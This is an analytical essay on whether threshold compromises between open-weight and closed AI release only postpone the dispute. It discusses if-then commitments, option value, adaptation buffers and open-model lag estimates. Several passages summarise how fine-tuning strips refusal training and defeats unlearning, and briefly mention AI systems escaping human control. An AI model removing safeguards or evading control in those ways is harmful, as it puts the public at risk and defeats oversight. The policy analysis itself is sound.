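# The Deferred-Conflict Problem in AI Governance Compromises Based on Capability Thresholds

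## The dispute over open AI models and the compromise by threshold

The deferred-conflict problem is an objection to a common compromise over powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some people want developers to keep the most capable models under their own control, and others want developers to publish them for anyone to use. The compromise leaves models open until they reach a defined dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and then restricts them. The objection is that this only postpones the dispute until a model reaches that threshold, when both sides have more to lose, lobbyists push harder and people disagree about the evidence.

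### Open weights and closed access

A current AI model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them through expensive training on very large amounts of data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who has the weights has the product of that spending.

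Some AI developers let only their own staff use a model. Others let the public use it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or pay to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. In all these cases access is closed, and the weights (the model's parameters) stay on the company's servers. When a model has open weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code that the term normally implies.

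A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive on private disks and reappear elsewhere. A company can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, but people running downloaded copies may never install the fix. Licence terms also give little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

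Release also lets other people remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the operator of a hosted model can add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is part of the released weights, and fine-tuning can undo it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, collects the evidence on how easily this can be done. A small number of harmful training examples is enough, and an attacker can get the model to write them. Methods meant to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data holds up about ten times better against hostile fine-tuning, according to Bengio and colleagues,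 although a user can still give the missing information to the finished model.

Few people can strip the safeguards from the largest models, which take a lot of computing power and skill to run, let alone retrain. But one capable team can do it and republish the altered copy for everyone else. Since copies also cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing their misuse as a shared international interest.

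### The case for restriction

Advocates of restriction want limits or licences on the release of the most capable models because release is irreversible. A company that holds back a safe model can still publish it later, but if it publishes a dangerous one, it cannot undo the mistake, which affects everyone. The advocates therefore argue that companies should wait for evidence of safety before publishing.

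How much this matters depends on what a model could help someone do, and biology is the usual worst case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a developer of closed models, worries that a sufficiently capable model could let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence against them would take years even if all went well. In computer security, attackers and defenders can often use the same tools. If Amodei is right, biology lacks that balance, and giving everyone the same model would not put defenders on equal terms with attackers. He presents this as a worry that testing before release should check, and it remains a conjecture until someone runs those tests.

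The record so far does not much reassure advocates of restriction, either. Özcan and colleagues concede that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but earlier models may have lacked the ability to enable it. Without systematic testing, people might discover only after a model's release that it was dangerous. Bengio and colleagues add that risk can accumulate across releases. When regulators assess a new release by its "marginal risk" (what it adds to the risk from tools already available), each increase may look acceptable while the total grows.

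Restriction advocates also fear loss of control, meaning AI systems that act in ways their makers and users did not intend and that nobody can stop. Open release could make this worse because nobody can shut down every copy of a downloaded model, whereas a company can shut down its own servers. This inference is reasonable but has little evidence behind it yet, so for now the case for restriction rests mostly on misuse. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

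### The case for openness

Openness advocates want models to be widely available to promote competition, scrutiny and access, and because they fear concentrated power. If a handful of companies in one or two countries owned the most capable models, those companies would decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and everyone else would have to take their word for how the models behave. Open weights make it cheaper to enter the market and spread the ability to build, test and govern AI beyond the current leaders.

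Advocates of restriction find scrutiny the hardest part of this case to dismiss, because it concerns safety. Outside researchers who have a model's weights can look for bugs and biases and compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights. Security teams can run an open model on their own equipment and adapt it to find weaknesses before attackers do.

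The benefits of access are more everyday. An organisation can keep sensitive records on its own premises instead of sending them to a supplier. Developers can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company thinks is worth serving. Bengio and colleagues warn that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk being excluded from the benefits of AI altogether.

In reply to concerns about misuse, openness advocates argue that closed access is less safe than it looks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both an open model, Llama-2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose owner offered fine-tuning as a service. Restricting the distribution of weights would therefore not fix this weakness. This is a good argument against assuming that closed models are safe, but a weaker one against restriction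 itself, since the owner of a hosted model can still limit use and close an abuser's account. Closed weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Openness advocates would therefore rather tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", in the words of Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), than presume that closed systems are safer.

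Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether biology favours the attacker or whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning, and research could narrow it. But the two camps also differ on how much risk to accept and on how much they fear a few companies holding so much power. They could still disagree about whether to allow a certain release even if both accepted that it would give thousands of small firms and laboratories a tool they could not otherwise afford, and would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in a hundred thousand.

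### Thresholds of compute and of capability

The two cases conflict over only some models. Bengio and colleagues write that when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. Amodei calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes him as writing that his company has never advocated a ban. A natural compromise is therefore a capability threshold, with openness below it and restriction above.

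*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity can describe the developer (its number of employees), the cost of the model, the model itself (its score on a test) or the model's impact (its number of users).

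Most AI rules up to early 2025 set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. An executive order by President Biden, which President Trump has since revoked, set one at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and whoever runs the computing facility may be able to confirm the figure. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations, and because it doesn't account for how they will distribute the model. Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework that would cover large developers training models with more than 10²⁵ operations, suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense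 later, since the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall.

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which stricter rules apply. It fits the purpose better, since ability is what people fear, but it is much harder to apply. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and even then experts disagree about how to measure them. For open weights, the threshold has to be applied in the short time between training and publication.

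### The five parts of a threshold compromise

A threshold compromise is an agreement to leave models open below a capability threshold and restrict them above it. It generalises the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place".

1. The capability. The agreement has to name the ability that triggers restriction, precisely enough that different readers would pick out the same models.
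2. The test. Somebody has to measure the ability, and for open weights the model as released is the wrong thing to measure. Tse and colleagues recommend testing what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. They also argue that an open model should count as over the line at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot control access afterwards.
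3. The judge. A developer, a government institute or an outside auditor reads the results and declares a crossing, the moment when a model reaches the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues take a warning from an earlier AI rule in New York: where companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not.
4. The consequence. Restriction need not mean secrecy. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But the consequence has to arrive before publication. If a judge moves a model over the line afterwards, all that remains is to strengthen society's defences against it.
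5. The procedure for revision. Technology changes, and so does the world around it. Tse and colleagues point out that the same model can be too dangerous for one society and tolerable for another with better defences, so a line drawn today may be wrong in two years, in either direction.

Real proposals seldom supply all five. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, brought together people from AI companies, universities and civil society in Bellagio, Italy. Eighteen of them signed *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024), which sets out seven points of emerging consensus. The signatories included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, both closely associated with open models, and of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They agreed that open models have a lasting and positive role, and they lacked compelling evidence that any major company had released one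 it clearly should not have. But they also agreed that some future models could pose risks that call for "precautionary friction", such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected outsiders limited access.

That specifies a consequence but leaves out the other four parts. The signatories described the remaining debate as one about where to draw practical lines, and deferred it to a list of seventeen open questions. The list records a split over testing. Some signatories hoped that better evaluations would show how close models were to a danger zone, while others expected continued dispute over where that zone was. They also described release decisions as value judgments shaped by the decision-maker's tolerance for risk. So even people who had agreed on the form of the compromise doubted that measurement alone would settle how to apply it.

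Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose a more detailed, tiered scheme under which most models could stay open. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, would move to restricted channels if it exceeded defined safety thresholds but still offered clear scientific benefit. Credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme, much as they now apply for sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank, and others could work with it in closed test environments without access to its weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead the development of the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Some models might not fit any safe tier, and most of the world would then have no access to them.

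The scheme describes consequences in fair detail and names candidates to set the tests. It does not yet specify which test result puts a model over the threshold, or whose ruling would bind a developer who objects. It does place the burden of proof on developers, who should open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks. An openness advocate who wants harm demonstrated before a model is restricted could accept the tiers but reject that rule, and the choice between the two rules decides every case in which the evidence is unclear. Özcan and colleagues give an example of how such cases arise. The US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both studied AI and biological misuse, and concluded that making a biological threat with the systems of the time still required substantial expertise. But they examined different kinds of tools, and RAND described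 the danger as far more urgent.

The deferred-conflict argument applies to gaps of this kind. A deferred conflict is a dispute that an agreement postpones to a later event instead of resolving. The argument has four premises and a conclusion. (1) A threshold compromise fixes the point at which restriction begins but leaves open the dispute over values, namely how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for the sake of competition, scrutiny, access and dispersed power. (2) The stakes are higher when a model crosses the threshold than when the parties sign the agreement, because that model is both more useful and more dangerous than any they had before them when they signed. (3) Lobbying is stronger at the crossing, because companies and governments by then know what they would lose from a restriction. (4) Uncertainty is a greater obstacle at the crossing, because the parties must now agree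 that a particular model has the dangerous ability, whereas before they had only to agree that such an ability would be dangerous. (5) The dispute therefore returns, and the parties have to settle it in worse conditions than when they postponed it.

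## Why both sides can agree before the threshold is reached

Both sides can accept a threshold compromise because no model has reached the threshold when they sign it. Openness advocates lose nothing immediately, and restriction advocates get a promise of limits that they could not have won as an immediate rule. Holden Karnofsky made the fullest case for such deals in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He had helped develop the idea the year before with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

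### Different forecasts, one rule

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He imagines a college-educated person with no deep expertise and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model reaches the threshold (he calls it a tripwire) if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot do both must not deploy or keep the model.

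People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can all accept this rule. Those who expect it soon think the rule will soon require serious safeguards, while those who expect it very late, or never, think the rule will require little more than some tests. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, made the same point in a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. He said that much of the argument over AI policy comes down to clashing intuitions about the speed of progress, and that policies of this kind "let you sidestep that debate". He added that people who think the dangers are distant or bogus "shouldn't be upset", because if they are right, the policy will never require anything.

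Painter's reasoning works for people who object only to the forecast, but Karnofsky had hoped for a wider coalition. In an earlier essay, *We're Not Ready* (2023), he described several groups who he thought should support a conditional pause in AI development, though they would reject an immediate one. (He disclosed there that he is married to the president of Anthropic and so has a financial interest in the company, which he joined in 2025.) Some people find the dangers far-fetched. Others expect them soon but trust that safeguards will be ready in time. A third group thinks the risks are real but fairly small, and cares more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Painter's reasoning satisfies the first group, and also the second, provided the safeguards arrive. It does much less for the third group, because they may fully expect the threshold to be crossed, and the restriction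 will then take away the national advantage they care about most.

The coalition is narrower for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can build the safeguards and then release it. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so Karnofsky considers a stricter commitment that nobody may release a model with the tripwire ability as an open model. Someone who trusts in safeguards would find no reassurance in this commitment unless somebody invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

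Karnofsky acknowledged that some risks might justify tighter security and use limits for closed models without justifying the loss of the benefits of open ones, and he left open whether any particular commitment makes sense for open models. He hoped the debate would shift from whether open models are good or bad to where the tripwires are and how to test for them. Those questions are easier to make progress on, but answering them would not settle how much benefit to give up for how much safety, and he concedes in his caveat about open models that this is still in dispute.

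### The deal as a bet

Negotiation researchers call an arrangement like this a contingent agreement. *It's a Bet!* (2005), a psychology paper on how negotiators reach such agreements, describes them as bets on a future event, which therefore build on the parties' different expectations.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Gains and losses are relative to what each side would expect if there were no deal and both kept campaigning. Openness advocates gain 30 from being left alone now and lose 100 if a later model crosses the threshold and regulators restrict it, which they think has a 10% chance of happening. Restriction advocates lose 20 by dropping their campaign for immediate limits and gain 100 if a later model crosses the threshold and is restricted, which they think has a 70% chance of happening.

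| | Openness advocates | Restriction advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Openness now | +30 | −20 |
| Restriction after a crossing | −100 | +100 |
| Estimated chance of a crossing | 10% | 70% |
| Expected value at signing | 30 − 10 = +20 | −20 + 70 = +50 |
| Still to come once a model has crossed | −100 | +100 |

Both sides sign the compromise. When a model crosses the threshold, both sides' estimate of the chance rises to 1. By then the openness advocates have already gained their 30 and the restriction advocates have already lost their 20, so those amounts no longer affect either side's decision. The restriction now means a loss of 100 for the openness advocates and a gain of 100 for the restriction advocates. If someone proposed the same restriction as a new measure that day, the openness advocates would refuse it.

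People who make an ordinary bet can give their stakes to a third party, who pays the winner. In a threshold compromise, the losers still hold their models, money and political connections, and it would be worth it for them to spend up to 100 on a sure way out of the deal.

Most of the deal's appeal in this example comes from the difference in forecasts. If both sides had put the chance at 25%, each would have expected to gain 5, for a total of 10. With their actual forecasts, they expect to gain a total of 70. The additional 60 comes entirely from their disagreement about a fact, and they cannot both be right.

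Economists have reason to distrust gains of that kind. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, note that people commonly welcome trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but that when trade is based on incompatible beliefs, somebody may be mistaken. They therefore propose a stricter test, under which a deal counts as an improvement only if everyone wants it and there is some belief that all the parties could share and still want it.

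The example passes that test, but narrowly. Openness advocates would sign at any chance below 30% and restriction advocates at any chance above 20%, so both would sign under any shared forecast between 20% and 30%. If restriction advocates had to give up 35 instead of 20, they would need a chance above 35%, and no shared forecast would suit both sides. They would still sign, because at their own forecast of 70% they would expect to gain 35. That deal would be purely a bet, which one side accepts only because it has misjudged the odds. In *Speculative Contracts*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2005) analyse contracts as bets between people with different prior beliefs, and give over-optimism as one source of those differences. A developer could sign in good faith, doubting that any of its models will become dangerous, and be dismayed when one does.

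### What a crossing can settle

In the example, the probabilities are beliefs about facts, while the gains and losses mostly reflect values. Crossing the threshold settles whether a model with the dangerous ability would appear, if the test results are clear, but leaves open how much risk the benefits of openness are worth.

However, the openness advocates' loss of 100 rests partly on a factual assumption that evidence could change, which is that a restriction would prevent no harm. Suppose an openness advocate opposes limits because she doubts the danger, but would value preventing it at 150 if it were real. When she signs, she gives this no weight, so she expects to gain 20, as before. When the threshold is crossed, the test results begin to persuade her. She still loses 100 in openness under the restriction, but she now weighs that loss against 150 multiplied by her confidence that the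 danger is real. Once she is more than two-thirds sure, she prefers the restriction, and nobody has to hold her to the deal. If she becomes certain, the restriction is worth +50 to her.

Now take an openness advocate who fears concentrated power. He also values preventing the harm at 150, but he thinks the downside of a restriction grows as models get stronger, because a stronger model gives more power to the few who are allowed to keep it. By the time the threshold is crossed, he puts that downside at 200. He could have foreseen this and still signed, since 30 minus 10% of 200 leaves +10. But once the threshold is crossed, the restriction is worth −50 to him, even if he is certain that the danger is real. A test that shows a model can do the work of rare experts also shows how much its owner would gain from being the only one to have it, so the same result that wins her over can harden his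 opposition.

How fiercely the dispute returns depends on which of two objections is more common among openness advocates. The industry letter that Microsoft published calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms, and evidence could move someone who holds that position. Evidence is much less likely to move someone who objects to a handful of companies deciding who may use AI. Many openness advocates make both arguments. They don't have to choose between them until a model crosses the threshold, and they may not know which one they would drop.

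Restriction advocates may not regard the matter as settled either. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that agreeing that certain conditions would justify a pause does not mean agreeing that no others would. He thought the most valuable step was to agree that the world must prepare for a pause, and that people could revise the conditions later. He himself would have preferred the world to pause immediately. An openness advocate might sign a threshold compromise believing that it protects everything below the threshold, while a restriction advocate regards it as a first step towards further restrictions. In that case the dispute could reopen before any model comes near the threshold.

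### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Postponing a dispute over values can be reasonable, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has given the best-known defence of doing so. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argues that law is possible among people who sharply disagree about basic values because they make "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they settle on a result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper principles. People can support a law to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because they want stable ecosystems or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense without sharing a theory of punishment.

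Sunstein also describes the United States Sentencing Commission, which had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Its seven members disagreed about how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved, and they lacked evidence about which sentences would best deter crime. So they gave up on a general theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences.

Agreements of this kind let people with little time reach decisions without first settling their philosophical disagreements. They also allow people to respect one another's convictions, and leave room for views to change. Sunstein's most relevant point for the deferred-conflict problem is that they make losing less serious. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has ruled out their convictions and they may win another time.

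That consolation is weaker for a threshold compromise than in court, where someone who loses one case may win the next. Leading models tend to become more capable, so once one crosses a threshold, most of its successors will be above it too. An openness advocate who loses the decision about that model has probably lost the decisions about later models as well, while a restriction advocate who loses it cannot reverse it, because nobody can recall published weights. Sunstein calls the virtues of these agreements partial, and he was thinking mainly of judges, who decide many cases and must keep working together.

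It also matters how specific the agreement is. Sunstein describes agreements on particular results, but also looser ones in which people accept a general principle and disagree about what it requires. Legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and left the details to people who took no part in the agreement. A threshold such as "helps a novice make a biological weapon" is closer to "a margin of safety" until somebody attaches a test and a score to it, even though it sounds as definite as a speed limit. Whoever writes the first such threshold also lacks the kind of long record of past decisions that the Sentencing Commission averaged.

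Even a vague agreement can be useful. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions. People who insisted on settling every application in advance might never agree on a constitution, and the same could be true of a rule for AI.

Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about long-term and possibly catastrophic ones. They thought such an agreement suited cases where the underlying dispute looked intractable and the practical need was urgent. One of their examples is norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some researchers may want caution because they fear criminals and disinformation, and others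 because they fear the eventual open development of very advanced systems, but both can support the same norms. Together, they would offer policymakers a single set of proposals. Rules that do not depend on one forecast of AI progress should also stay useful for longer.

In these examples, both camps want the same policy at the same time, whereas the parties to a threshold compromise want opposite things once a model crosses the threshold. They have agreed only on how to decide which side gets its way. This makes the limits that Stix and Maas acknowledge more serious for threshold compromises. Because an incompletely theorized agreement skips the underlying dispute, the parties may not know where it stops applying, and it may suddenly break down as AI changes. Stix and Maas call such an agreement a stopgap, and people who use one too early may cut short a conversation that would have led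 both sides to prefer some other policy. The worst outcome is agreement on vague principles alone, which hides the disagreement and leads to no action.

Their remedy is to tie the agreement to a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. For a threshold compromise, that would mean a named test and a passing score. The parties would then have less room to dispute what they had promised. But this wouldn't help the man who fears concentrated power, because he would understand the promise and still be 50 worse off for keeping it.

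### What restriction advocates gave up

Restriction advocates also have reason to hesitate before signing because they could spend the same effort on something else. In 2026, after Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause at its own thresholds, Oliver Habryka argued that they had chosen badly. Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that serves the AI safety community. About three years earlier, he wrote, that community could either urge governments to slow AI down directly, above all by limiting the compute that companies use for training, or ask people who were not yet convinced of the danger for conditional promises. Most of the money and talent went into conditional promises. Testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research were to supply the "if", and people inside companies and governments would work out the "then". Habryka thought that there were no clear tests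 of capability, that no company or country had truly signed up, and that politicians had shown more appetite for regulating AI directly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many people worried about AI saw the companies' policies as a de facto compromise. As they saw it, a developer could acceptably go ahead for now in return for having to pause later if it could not meet its conditions.

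Karnofsky replied to Habryka that political will for any kind of slowdown had fallen well short of his hopes, and that some of the original hopes for conditional commitments now looked untenable. But he thought this was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no appetite for limits on the size of training runs. Habryka answered that he had meant measures that take effect at once, such as liability for harm caused by AI or a moratorium on new data centres, rather than a sudden pause in 2023. As signs of interest, he cited SB 1047, a Californian bill with liability provisions, and Senator Bernie Sanders's support for a data-centre moratorium.

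In the terms of the bet, Karnofsky and Habryka disagree about how much advocates of restriction gave up, which the example set at 20. How much they could reasonably give up depends on how likely the promise is to hold when a model crosses the threshold. The example assumed that it would hold. With a 70% chance of a crossing, a promise that is certain to hold is worth 70 to them, so giving up 20 is worthwhile only if the promise has at least about a 29% chance of holding. If Karnofsky is right that direct regulation was hardly available, they may have given up only 5, and a chance of about 7% would have been enough. If Habryka is right that a good deal was available, they may have given up 60, and the promise would have needed a chance of about 86%. Doubt about enforcement makes the deal more attractive to openness advocates, who expect to gain 25 instead of 20 if they think the promise has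 an even chance of holding.

Habryka's claim is true only if effort moved from direct regulation to conditional promises and direct regulation had a fair chance of success. The evidence for the move is mixed. Habryka first estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into conditional plans. He later accepted that he had overstated some of his ratios, and guessed that Anthropic's policy was responsible for 15 to 20% of the work on such plans. Karnofsky objected that interest in testing models for dangerous abilities came before if-then commitments, and that the testing has other uses. Bills and speeches show that some politicians were interested in direct regulation, but California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

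Habryka's statement that no company signed up is too strong if taken literally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's and finds that these became a basis for regulation in several places. Habryka could fairly reply that a framework is not much of a commitment if the company that wrote it can rewrite it at will. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2026 that regulation had not come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

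Karnofsky's claim holds only if advocates could not have changed the lack of appetite for a slowdown. If most of them spent those years asking for conditional promises, that choice may partly explain the weak demand for immediate limits. The claim also has to cover the measures Habryka had in mind, and politicians who would never vote for a pause might still vote for liability rules.

Karnofsky also argued that a worldwide pause in 2023, even if it had been politically possible, would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause. In his view, by stopping that early the world would have given up many chances to learn about AI safety and prevented almost no catastrophic risk. The strength of this case for waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime and on whether a pause is still possible once they have learned it.

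## What is gained by waiting for the threshold

Karnofsky's case for waiting assumes that people will use the time well. If they do, they may be better placed to settle the dispute when a model crosses the threshold. By then, scientists may have built new tests, companies may have repaired vulnerable software, and governments may have institutes that can judge a model competently. More would be at stake than when the compromise was signed, but both sides would know more and have better protection.

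### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked out this argument for decisions about nature. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Developers who wait a year can still build, but once they have built, nobody can restore the wilderness. Claude Henry reached a similar result that year for irreversible investments in general. Someone who compares only today's expected costs and benefits will choose the irreversible course too often, because she ignores what she could learn by waiting. The value of being able to act on that knowledge is called option value.

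Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights today. Publication would bring benefits worth 20, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause harm worth 200. Publishing now is therefore worth 20 − 40 = −20, and keeping the model closed for good is worth 0. The developer could also hold the model back while somebody tests it, losing 5 because the benefits are delayed. With a perfect test, the developer publishes only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11. If the test is uninformative, the developer faces the original choice again and keeps the model closed, so waiting is worth −5.

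Real tests fall in between. Suppose a test clears every safe model but also some dangerous ones, each causing net damage of 180. If it catches 90% of dangerous models, waiting is worth 7.4. If it catches fewer than about 70%, the developer would do better to close the model permanently right away. So delay has no value of its own in this example, and a compromise that postpones a decision without funding good tests may lose the 5 and gain nothing.

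The same arithmetic applies to models that look fairly safe. If the chance of danger is 5%, publishing at once is worth 10, but waiting for a perfect test is worth 0.95 × 20 − 5 = 14. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 3%, although publishing at once has a positive expected value at any chance below 10%.

"Open until the threshold" therefore favors release for models just below the line, because it lets developers publish them immediately even when another few months of testing would be worthwhile. A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall open weights once they are published. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty 2025 update to its closed model GPT-4o but could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

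Openness advocates have two good replies. First, waiting can also do permanent damage. If a few companies use the months of delay to lock in customers and suppliers, the loss is much more than 5, and later publication may not undo it. Second, people learn some things only from a release. Casper and colleagues note that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the frontier. A staged release partly answers the second reply, since a developer can give outsiders partial access, watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans.

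### Adaptation buffers

In the example, a developer can keep a dangerous model closed for good, but Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that society can keep a dangerous ability out of reach for good. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she points out that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

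She compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on access to AI that can help with bioweapons would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

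Toner nevertheless takes the danger seriously, and she criticises openness advocates who argue only that restriction will fail. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. The buffer can open earlier if tests make it clear that a leading model will soon have the capability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will later be able to do. Once the buffer closes, people depend on whatever defences they have built.

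For computer security, she suggests training the operators of power grids and similar systems, building the newest AI abilities into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological attacks, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She calls the list a sketch and says she is no expert in either field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes similar measures, such as tools that quickly patch critical infrastructure and genetic sequencing of wastewater to detect a spreading pathogen early. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to make society resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

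Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can postpone its end by temporarily keeping the newest abilities private, and she supports limited restriction for that purpose. Researchers can bring forward its start by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. She thought the buffer had already begun for models' ability to help novices create known pathogens, although experts still dispute the biological evidence. Defenders also have to be told about new abilities. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that society's measures depend on the time between a company's disclosure to governments and the spread of the ability to dangerous people, so defenders lose three months if a company keeps a discovery to itself for that long.

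Toner's proposal could make the dispute milder when the threshold is crossed, because the parties would be arguing about a delay instead of a permanent restriction. A permanent restriction left the openness advocate who fears concentrated power 50 worse off. If he loses only 40 from a one-year delay, and it gives defenders time to prevent half the harm, a benefit he values at 75, he gains 35 overall and has a reason to keep the deal. The parties would still need to agree on the length of the delay, perhaps by tying it to the measured lag of open models. And if nobody builds the defences, he loses 40 and the harm still arrives a year later.

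That last possibility is a serious weakness. A threshold compromise specifies what developers should withhold, but it does not oblige a government or a water company to spend anything on defence. Toner calls for several large, urgent projects for each threat, and many organisations would have to carry them out.

She also admits that her strategy might fail even if people pursue it. AI could advance so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Critical infrastructure may prove too hard to overhaul in time. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Models just below the threshold would need the smallest improvement to cross it, which is another reason to be careful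 about them.

Biology is the hardest case. If Amodei is right that defences against engineered viruses would take years, a buffer of a few months will be too short to develop them. Governments could still fill stockpiles and screen DNA orders, but they would have to start well before a model reaches the threshold. Toner also does not claim that adaptation would protect anyone from AI systems that escape human control, so restriction advocates who worry mainly about loss of control would get little from her version of the deal.

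### How long the buffer is

Researchers estimate the buffer by finding the best open-weight model and measuring how much earlier a closed model performed as well. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its first public estimate for cyber capabilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a lag of about three months on an index of general ability.

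These figures look further apart than they are because the researchers used different end dates. AISI counted from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Epoch AI and Raschka counted to the date of their estimates, so their figures grow by a day for every day without a new open model. The table gives both counts. The Epoch AI row uses the scores in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, which place the open model GLM-5.3 between two closed models from March and April.

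| Estimate | Open model | Closed model(s) with similar results | Lag at open release | Lag at date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | about 5 months |
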